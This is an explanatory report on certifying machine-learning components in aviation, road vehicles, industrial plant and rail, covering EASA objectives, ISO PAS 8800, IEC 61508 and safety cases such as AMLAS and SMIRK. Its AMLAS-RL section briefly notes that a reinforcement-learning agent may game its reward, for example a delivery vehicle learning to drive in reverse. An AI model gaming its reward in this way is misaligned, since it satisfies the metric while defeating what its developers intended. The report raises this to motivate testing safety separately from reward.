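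This works only if engineers do not alter the model's behaviour between the two verifications, so changes such as pruning (removing weights) or quantisation (storing them with fewer digits) belong before the first one. The separation also lets a manufacturer that moves an approved model to a new computer keep the evidence on data and training and repeat mostly the implementation steps. The computer may still cause problems. Graphics processors, which run many networks, have complicated interactions and sometimes unpredictable timing, and EASA says existing hardware guidance does not account for them.

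After the second verification, the applicant assesses whether the checks were complete, a step EASA calls "verification of verification". Reviewers reassess the ODD, confirm that the test data cover it, and look for requirements that no test addressed. Like code coverage for conventional software, this step is meant to build confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour.

The suggested evidence includes a performance evaluation that covers every pair of ODD conditions. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 1,125 pairs of ranges, which a team can test. Testing every pair would have exposed the invented locomotive's trouble with people kneeling at night. It could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as someone kneeling at night in the rain.

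### Grading the objectives

Depending on the assurance level, EASA requires an applicant to satisfy an objective with an independent check, requires the applicant to satisfy it without one, or lets the applicant decide whether to address it. What some objectives require also changes with the level. At higher levels, no example in the test set may also appear in the training data, whereas EASA might accept some overlap in low-criticality applications. Allowing overlap saves money on data collection but makes the test score less informative.

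A second scale describes how people and the system divide the work. At Level 1, the AI supports a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can choose and perform actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. Issue 02 covers the first two levels. The scale is largely separate from criticality, because even a display that only advises the pilot can be safety-critical.

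For aircraft, EASA will also initially limit learned components to DAL C, which rules them out at DAL A and B. The limit is DAL D for models that learn from unlabelled data. EASA set these limits because operators have little experience with such systems and applicants have no agreed way of meeting some of the harder objectives.

Designers of conventional systems can sometimes build a critical function from independent components, each developed to a lower level than the function as a whole. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside an AI/ML constituent, so an applicant cannot avoid the cap by putting two level C networks in one constituent and claiming level B for the pair.

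### The draft industry standard

EASA's objectives leave much of the method open, and the industry is writing a standard to specify it. The joint committee that produced the 2021 gap analysis is drafting one document with two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the committee described its seventh draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

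The central concept is the ML constituent, which the committee defines as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, treated as a single entity for assurance. It marks the boundary between the conventional process and the new one. In a runway detector, the constituent would include the network and the code that resizes each image, because a network trained on images resized one way may do badly on images resized another way. The camera and the cockpit display would be outside it. The constituent may contain several pieces of hardware and software, or be part of a single piece.

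The process above this boundary does not change, so engineers still carry out the usual hazard analysis. If that analysis assigns the constituent a level above DAL C, they cannot use the standard. The first issue covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, that are trained offline and then fixed. The committee regards a deployed model as ordinary software that is qualified if and only if it is correct. "Correct" here has to mean that the model stays within its permitted error rate. A detector allowed to fail on one approach in 10,000 can be correct and still miss a runway, so the designers of the surrounding system must plan for that miss.

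The cap matches EASA's for aircraft but not for air traffic control, which has its own scale of software assurance levels (SWAL), with 1 as the highest. The draft extends to SWAL 2, while Issue 02 excludes SWAL 1 and 2. Unless one of the documents changes, a supplier of ground software could follow the whole standard and still have a product EASA will not accept.

Progress has been slow. The first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It lists the report on use cases for June 2027, along with another on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Companies that adopt the standard immediately will not have the official examples.

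### Rulemaking in Europe and the United States

EASA has started to turn its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote them in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal addresses Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), covers both supervised and unsupervised learning.

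This first proposal is generic. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second was to follow in 2026 and carry the framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. An EASA rulemaking document lists the regulations affected, including those on pilot and controller licensing, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a report from the agency's demonstrations in Cologne, shows that EASA was still moving towards domain-specific requirements in September 2026. The domains matter because a licensing authority and an aircraft certification office look at different evidence. For example, pilots might have to be trained to recognise when the runway detector has left its ODD, and the W does not produce a syllabus for that training.

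EASA is also expanding its technical guidance. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026), released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In September, EASA (2026) described the whole programme to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and told them that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the reliance placed on the system.

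The FAA has taken a more incremental approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes to start with lower-risk uses and expand as experience accumulates, using the existing certification system and industry standards. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The roadmap contains principles and planned work but has no counterpart to EASA's long list of objectives.

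American researchers have been studying the methods in parallel. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current verification and validation methods and reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. A European applicant can read in advance what the regulator is likely to want, including some things the applicant may be unable to supply. In the United States, applicants probably depend more on discussions about each project, at least until ARP6983 is published.

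### An early trial: the runway sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues tested an extended development process on a network that detects and reads the signs beside taxiways and runways. An earlier version of the system met the objectives for DAL D, a low criticality level at which *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* had found conventional methods sufficient. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they upgraded the system to the more stringent DAL C.

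To reach DAL C, Dmitriev and colleagues combined assurance techniques specific to machine learning with architectural mitigation, which means arranging the system so that a fault in one component does not make the whole system fail. Part of the confidence at DAL C therefore comes from the design around the network. The trial was a research project in which the developers judged their own compliance, so it cannot show how a certification authority would have ruled.

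The three uses they describe for the classifier illustrate where the cap falls. It could show pilots the signs it has found. It could trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without the controller's approval. Or it could feed the system that steers an autonomous aircraft, which might require DAL B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. The network's task is much the same in all three, but EASA's current policy does not allow the last use.

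### Objectives that nobody can fully check

Critics of this approach can point to objectives that applicants can check only by experiment, or cannot check at all. LM-04, on generalisation bounds, is the clearest case. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than it did on its training data. EASA gives a standard formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

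Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the type of model is. With a d of one million, 100 million training images and a δ of 1%, the formula gives a gap of about 0.23. Under this bound, a detector with no errors in training could still fail on 23% of new images. The bound is too loose to help a team whose detector must fail on no more than one approach in 10,000.

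EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests calculating a bound from the test results instead. This bound does not depend on the model's flexibility but requires a large test set, so meeting the objective then means more testing. EASA expected better methods from MLEAP, a research project it managed on generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

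Proofs of robustness have a similar limit. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to one particular image. EASA's assessment is that current methods appear limited to such local results, whereas the stability objectives cover the whole ODD. EASA says in Issue 02 that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives. An applicant could still produce a document for each objective, and the file would look complete while important properties remained unproven.

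The defence of the approach is that its requirements are proportionate and it caps the permitted DAL. EASA excludes DAL A and B because it knows that some objectives lack a reliable method. It limits unsupervised learning to DAL D partly because generalisation bounds are difficult to provide. Where the evidence on the model is insufficient, applicants must consider an additional layer of protection around it. At DAL C, a failure should not by itself destroy the aircraft, and a target such as 10⁻⁴ per approach is low enough to be meaningful for safety but high enough that testers may be able to measure it.

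This is a good defence of what EASA accepts now, but a weaker plan for going further. EASA says it will revisit the cap after more experience with these techniques, and years of service at DAL C would reveal failures that testing missed. But that experience would not tighten the formula for large networks or extend a proof from one image to a whole ODD. Proposed Issue 03 makes this more pressing, because removing the pilot removes the person who would notice a misread sign. Before a learned component can steer an autonomous aircraft at DAL A, someone will have to find new methods for those objectives, or EASA will have to accept a different kind of evidence.

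## Road vehicles and industry: extending functional safety standards to AI

Carmakers are also extending their existing process. Before ISO, the international standards body, published anything on AI safety in cars, it already had a standard for functions that work as built but not well enough to be safe. For example, a camera system that cannot pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky has no fault a mechanic could find. The standard is useful for AI because trained models mostly fail in this way.

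### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions caused by random hardware faults or by mistakes in hardware or software. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from functions that perform too poorly and from foreseeable misuse. Engineers applying it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a weakness. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both standards for AI.

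*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself, so the feature offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. This dangerous offer could have causes under all three standards.

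| Standard | What it covers | Possible cause of the wrong offer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | A memory fault corrupts the car's position |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient functions and foreseeable misuse | The sensors work, but cannot tell two parallel roads apart |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | The training data contained too few parallel roads |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, with C3 the hardest to control). The standard's grading table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower is rated QM (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality control is enough. The wrong offer scores S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so it is rated QM.

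Under ISO 21448, the same event needs a further risk assessment because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. Exposure does not affect that first decision, so an event too rare to receive an ASIL can still require safety work. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm report that some engineers take QM to mean that a component cannot cause a SOTIF hazard. This is a serious mistake with perception models, which often have a QM rating in cars whose drivers are supposed to supervise.

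Developers then set a limit for the remaining risk, for instance that the car must be no more dangerous than a competent human driver. They break this limit down into targets for each class of driving scenario and test the car against them in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

### From a safety requirement to a score

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, works through the specification's lifecycle using a network that detects stop signs.

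The lifecycle begins with safety requirements from the vehicle's designers. They decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, then divide by the number of signs a car will meet to get a limit for each sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so they also consider the frame rate, the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. Hawkins derives three requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

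Engineers cannot train a network directly on these requirements, so they refine them into AI safety requirements. Hawkins requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The network must reach this score at every listed level of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and on signs that are partly hidden or damaged. PAS 8800 requires a justification that meeting the refined requirements satisfies the original ones. Here, engineers must calculate real distances from the video images to relate a box's position on the screen to the 1.2-metre limit.

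A safety requirement can lose part of its meaning when engineers turn it into performance targets for a network. As with the invented locomotive, counting images is not enough, because a network can reach 95% while missing one sign in 20 in every image. Limiting false detections is not enough either, because at 30 frames per second a 1% error rate produces 18 false stop signs a minute, and the car is safe only if its decision software ignores isolated detections.

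### A separate lifecycle for the dataset

PAS 8800 gives the dataset its own lifecycle, and ISO lists the steps as requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Engineers also carry out a dataset safety analysis, in which they look for ways the data could be incomplete or wrong, work out the causes, and identify which AI safety requirement each defect could violate. They then write dataset requirements that prevent the defect or limit its effects.

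Each dataset requirement must trace to an AI safety requirement, and each AI safety requirement must trace to the data behind it. Engineers can then see which safety requirements to recheck when someone changes the data, and which ones have no data to support them. As in EASA's process, this restores some of the traceability that is lost with neural networks.

Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. The images come from German roads, but the car is for Britain, so the team removes signs that aren't used there. It trains the people who draw boxes around the signs and checks a random sample of their work. The dataset has too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones, made partly with generative AI. It checks a sample of these too.

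One dataset requirement is to include images of every viable combination of conditions. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, make 1,728 combinations. For 43 classes of sign, the total is 74,304, which is more than the number of images in the dataset. Some combinations can't occur, and Hawkins merges a few rare classes, but a team that wanted every sign in every condition would still have to rely heavily on synthetic images.

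### Verification, safety analysis and monitoring

The stop-sign team starts from a network built for an autonomous truck, trains many candidates and records its reasons for choosing one. People outside the team then create the verification data, including combinations of conditions that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Whether it passes depends on where "high" fog, the worst level in the requirements, falls on that scale. If high fog is thicker than 0.5, the network meets its requirements in only some of the specified conditions, and PAS 8800 requires the developer to report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. That team can add another sensor or exclude thick fog from the ODD.

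In the safety analysis of the AI system, engineers look for such weaknesses and their causes. They can use established methods like fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. Based on the findings, they may change the requirements, the data, the network's design or the tests.

An assurance argument covers the whole lifecycle and gives the reasons for believing the network is safe. Hawkins begins it with the first safety requirements and extends it after each stage as evidence accumulates. After release, the manufacturer monitors the system, collects data from the road and periodically re-evaluates the argument. The manufacturer must get new approval for any modified AI system before returning it to service.

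The details may change, because ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

### A neural network in place of a motor sensor

The controller of an electric motor needs the angle of the rotor, which a sensor normally measures. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) replace the sensor at higher speeds with a neural network that estimates the angle from the motor's currents and voltages. This saves money and space. They are engineers at the chipmaker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, and they combine the three road-vehicle standards in one V-model, with added phases for designing and verifying the AI.

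They define robustness as a condition that the network must meet for every disturbance m in a stated range:

Pr(d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α) ≥ p

Here T is the network's normal estimate, Tₘ is its estimate under the disturbance, and d is the difference between them. The tolerance α is 3°, and p is 95%. To find a tolerance, the engineers simulated errors in the angle and checked whether the motor's speed strayed by more than 2% for longer than 10 milliseconds. The speed often stayed within this limit even with larger errors, but they chose 3° to leave a margin.

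The engineers tested seven disturbances to the network's inputs. They took the ranges for scaling errors, constant offsets and random noise from the specifications of typical current sensors, and assumed plausible ranges for time shifts, brief faults, dropouts and frozen readings. Under five of the seven, more than 95% of the estimates stayed within 3°. The network did worse under constant offsets and time shifts, although the time shifts tested were longer than real systems usually experience.

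Three of the five passes are much less informative than they look, because the dropouts, frozen readings and brief faults affected only about 1% of the test data. A network that got every affected sample wrong could still have about 99% of its estimates within tolerance. Testers would have to score the affected samples separately to find out whether the network can handle a dropout.

The engineers also checked the conversion of the network to run on the car's processor, the step that EASA covers with a second verification. They allowed a total error of 1° from importing the model, storing its numbers with fewer digits, optimising it and generating code. The measured error was about 0.1°, assuming that code generation added none.

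For the operation phase, Scholz and colleagues tested four methods of detecting inputs unlike the training data. The best method for constant offsets flagged about 65% of samples at the largest offset, and the best for time shifts flagged about 78% at the largest shift. Neither was good enough, and no method worked for every disturbance. They recommend adding plausibility checks elsewhere in the system. They ran these experiments on a 6,000 rpm test motor, so the model would need retraining and new validation for a full-size vehicle motor.

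### AI-FSM and its case studies

Companies outside the car industry cannot simply adopt PAS 8800, but they have procedures for planning, assigning and checking safety work, known as functional safety management. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to those procedures. SAFEXPLAIN was a European Union project that ran from 2022 to 2025, with six partners led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

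AI-FSM keeps the V-model and adds phases for the learned component. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's report to the European Commission, describes three. In the first, the team must settle how it sets up its training and validation data; in the second, how it trains the model; and in the third, how the finished model makes predictions in operation. The first two correspond to the data and training phases of the common lifecycle, and the third to part of its operation phase. The project also matched system designs to how much safety responsibility the model carries.

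The partners planned one case study each for space, cars and rail. In the space case, a spacecraft approaches a satellite and a network estimates the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. AIKO, which led this case, describes in *SAFEXPLAIN* a live demonstration in 2025 with sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate disturbances to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly. AIKO doesn't report the number of anomalies or the rate of false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but does little to help estimate how often they would fail.

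The published accounts show less progress for cars and railways than for space. In July 2025, insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) described assisted braking and detecting anomalies in rail signalling or onboard equipment as intended uses, with full demonstrators due that September. An earlier notice for a project webinar, HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), called the scenarios for all three domains "toy examples". AIKO reports that the project validated its tools in each domain but gives results only for space.

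Engineers at the train maker Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, because of strict standards and regulations, the rail industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it.

### Why IEC 61508 discourages AI

AI faces a more basic obstacle in IEC 61508, the parent standard for industrial plant. The standard's software part has tables that grade techniques at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". The current edition, from 2010, marks two relevant techniques as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards: using AI to correct faults, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. A developer who still wants to use such a technique has to justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement.

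These entries do not literally cover a network that detects people near a machine and never changes after release. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets them more broadly, treating repeated learning as a kind of dynamic reconfiguration that functional safety standards prohibit or strongly discourage. This interpretation is convincing for a model that learns in service. The paper's better argument for a frozen model is that the standards contain no process for controlling risk during training. A developer can follow every recommended technique for the code that runs the network and still have no evidence that the weights are safe.

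Developers can get some guidance from ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The TS 22440 series is meant to develop this report into requirements. IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. The IEC registered the final draft of the software part for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Publication should follow in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The IEC has also revised the general part, adding more detailed requirements on competence and on how independent the people who check safety work must be.

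### Who chooses the thresholds

A company can follow these standards and still choose the thresholds its model must meet. TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing company, announced its first PAS 8800 certification in August. It covers the management processes of a research and development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. Good processes make a safe model more likely, but the certification does not cover any particular model. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that prescriptive standards can produce extensive documentation that is hard to adapt or trace. They also think it is difficult to rely on standards alone when one AI system does the whole driving task.

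Careful engineers can choose thresholds that contradict each other. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate PAS 8800 with a module that decides whether a car is inside its ODD. They require the module to be right at least 99% of the time and to give no more than one wrong answer in ten hours. If it answers five times a second, the rate they set for its confidence score, it gives 180,000 answers in ten hours, so the first requirement allows 1,800 wrong answers while the second allows one. They offer the figures only as a proof of concept, but a team setting real thresholds could make the same mistake and record that it had met the 99% requirement.

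The motor controller has a similar discrepancy. Scholz and colleagues translate their 1° limit on conversion errors into a mean squared error limit of 0.005, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 4°. Their network easily meets both limits, but a less accurate one could meet the squared-error limit and still violate the 1° limit.

One argument for the standards' approach is that no single threshold would suit every vehicle. A detection rate that is safe at 15 km/h with a second sensor may be deadly at motorway speed without one. PAS 8800 therefore requires developers to justify their refined requirements, and ISO includes guidance on designing thresholds and evaluating the assurance argument. ISO 21448 adds a risk limit that developers can relate to the model's score. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest, for example, measuring undesired events per kilometre and tightening the model's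 requirements if the rate is above the target.

This is a reasonable answer if someone outside the development team redoes the arithmetic. Anyone who converts the figures to the same units can see both contradictions above, but a reviewer who only confirms that each document exists would miss them.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German project on auditing AI, proposes a larger role for the assurance argument, which would replace the tables of techniques for each SIL. Developers would first argue that conventional software could hardly do the job. They would then have to show that they had reduced the probability of dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable and had correctly determined the remaining probability.

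## Building a safety case alongside development

The hypothetical locomotive met every criterion on its second attempt, but 12,000 test encounters without a miss are too few to show that its network misses at most one in 50,000. A network with five times the allowed miss rate would pass that test about 30% of the time. Each team did what its checkpoint required. This gap in the evidence becomes obvious only when somebody writes down the claim, the evidence, and why the evidence is supposed to support the claim.

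Engineers who favour safety cases start from the problem that a list of completed activities doesn't show that a system is safe. For conventional software, such lists at least rest on decades of experience with teams that followed them. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that machine learning has no established safety practice and that designs vary widely. Developers therefore have to explain how they made a particular system safe enough. If they write the argument during development, they can add evidence in each phase, and reviewers can decide at the checkpoint that ends it whether the argument still holds. A reviewer who disagrees can point to the faulty step in the argument while the team still has time to collect more data.

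Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), and standards or regulations now require them in nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or an analysis. The argument gives reasons to think the evidence supports the claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used way of drawing safety cases, arranges all three as a tree. Rectangles hold claims, called goals, and circles hold evidence, called solutions. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Other symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet.

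Part of the locomotive's safety case might look like this in outline:

- Goal G1: The network detects people well enough for driverless running at this depot.
  - Context C1: The locomotive runs at up to 15 km/h, by day or under floodlights, in dry weather or rain.
  - Assumption A1: It meets one person on the track per 100 hours.
  - Strategy S1: Argue separately about conditions inside and outside the ODD.
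    - Goal G2: Inside the ODD, the network misses at most one person in 50,000.
      - Solution Sn1: Report on 12,000 test encounters without a miss.
    - Goal G3: Outside the ODD, for example in fog, the locomotive stays parked.
      - Undeveloped (hollow diamond).

Drawing the argument exposes its weak points, though it doesn't improve the argument itself. Sn1 is too small to support G2 on its own, and nobody has explained who or what will notice the fog. The tree also records how the parts of the argument depend on each other. When the new workshop doubled the number of people on the track, A1 became false, and the limit in G2 was no longer strict enough.

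Engineers reuse safety arguments through patterns, which are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) trees with blanks for the details of a particular system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but they can also be dangerous because an argument that was sound for one system may not hold for another.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known safety case patterns for learned components come from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines them with a six-stage process that runs alongside development. The team ends each stage by filling in that stage's pattern with its own evidence. AMLAS covers only the learned component and is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

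| Stage | Inputs | Products | Claim to support | If the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements | Return to the system's hazard analysis |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements; the same descriptions | Requirements that a model can be tested against; results of validating them | The new requirements are a valid version of the original ones | Rewrite them, or return to stage 1 |
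| 3. Data management | Requirements from stage 2 | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Collect or relabel data, or return to stage 2 |
| 4. Model learning | Requirements; development data; internal test data | Model; log of design decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately, and it passes the internal tests | Train another candidate, or return to stage 3 |
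| 5. Model verification | Requirements; model; verification data | Verification results; justification of the tests | The model meets each requirement on data it has not met before | Return to stage 2, 3 or 4, depending on the cause |
| 6. Model deployment | System safety requirements; model; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Integration test results; logs of assumptions and known errors | The installed component meets its safety requirements | Return to whichever stage the fault came from |

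The safety requirements in the scoping stage are deliberately independent of machine learning. A requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, for example, would apply to any technology. Requirements can be less strict if another component or a person would catch the error, so a cancer screening model needs different requirements if a clinician examines each case independently. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety engineers passed down the right requirements, and the pattern records this assumption explicitly. If they got a requirement wrong, a team could complete all six stages and soundly argue that the component meets its requirements, even though it is unsafe.

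In stage 2, engineers turn each requirement into something they can measure on a model. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a rule that the model's box around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Engineers need at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness. They can validate the requirements by asking experts in the application, or by simulating a system that obeys them and checking whether it has accidents.

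The data must be relevant to the system, complete across its operating conditions, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train models on the development data, compare candidates on the internal test data, and leave the verification data untouched until they think a model is ready for release. Several candidates may pass the internal tests. Choosing between one that misses fewer stop signs and one that reports fewer that aren't there is a safety decision, and the team records its reasons in the log.

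Verification data can be unbalanced. Testers who are independent of the developers look for realistic situations that are likely to cause trouble and deliberately over-represent them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate on such data is not an estimate of the error rate in service.

At deployment, the team checks that the hardware and software match what it assumed during development, reruns the tests on the real computer, and plans how to monitor the component. This last stage may lead back to the first, as it did for a prostate cancer diagnosis system that Paterson and colleagues describe. During deployment, the team found that the system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue. The team had to reassess its original hazard analysis, which did not include this failure.

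### SMIRK, a public safety case

Companies rarely publish safety cases, so the fullest public application of AMLAS comes from a Swedish research project. With *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the code, 185 GB of data and the complete safety case for SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

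When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, part of a "safety cage", compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too different. The cage also applies simple rules, such as rejecting pedestrians that appear to be in the air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power. The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for a traffic cone or an animal. The developers consider ghost braking potentially fatal because the driver cannot counteract it.

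The ODD is very simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, AMLAS required 34 separate artefacts.

The team trained the network on three simulated adults and verified it on three other people: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the model ran the verification, using 208,884 images.

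| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

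The network alone reported too many false pedestrians. Adding the cage solved this but led to about 18 times as many misses at close range. The verification engineers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. However, the fourth requirement as written allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's figure was 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. One of the two limits must be a mistake.

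The cage's effect on detecting one pedestrian, a road worker, was worse than the averages show. Of the 2,762 misses the cage added, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were images of him. He appears in about a third of the verification images, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of his images at that range, over the 7% limit. The training data contained no road workers, which is probably why the cage rejected him. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly from then on, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking altogether. This did not happen in the simulator, where the car braked in all four scenarios with a road worker.

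Those scenarios were part of a test of the complete system. Six factors, including the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 combinations, which the team reduced to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. Both collisions count as passes because the criterion required only that braking begin. In a further 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and other basic shapes, SMIRK never braked.

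Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The simulator contains only what somebody adds to it, so the network was exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and a more realistic one might have changed the results. The team took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it was workable, but did not calculate it from a tolerable rate of collisions. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the records of who had contributed what.

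SMIRK is now dated. Its network has about 7.5 million weights and performs a single task, so its safety case is little help with the vision-language-action models that can control a whole car. But everything about SMIRK is public, so outsiders can check its safety argument against the numbers, which they cannot do with most commercial safety cases.

### Reinforcement learning and health care

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a numerical reward for good results instead of a fixed set of labelled examples, so stage 3 of AMLAS needs the biggest change. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties apply mainly to the simulator. For example, accuracy means that simulated vehicles move like real ones.

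In this version, called AMLAS-RL, the stage 4 log must include the reward function, because a model may earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could damage its load. Testers must therefore measure safety separately from reward and examine whole sequences of actions.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no longer than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. It reached the goal in 60.2% of 1,000 internal trials and appeared ready. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started the vehicle close to the obstacle. Its success rate fell to 57.6%, and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 timesteps. Because the vehicle failed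 two requirements, Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3 to re-evaluate all three plans.

The internal tests were too lenient about the unsafe zones because the team measured the average time across missions, while the requirement limits the time on each mission. A vehicle that averages 16 timesteps may exceed 20 on many missions. The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates whether a mathematical model of the system has a given property. The published formulas mix up the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a printing error. Still, a model checker's result supports a claim only if somebody has checked that the formula matches the claim.

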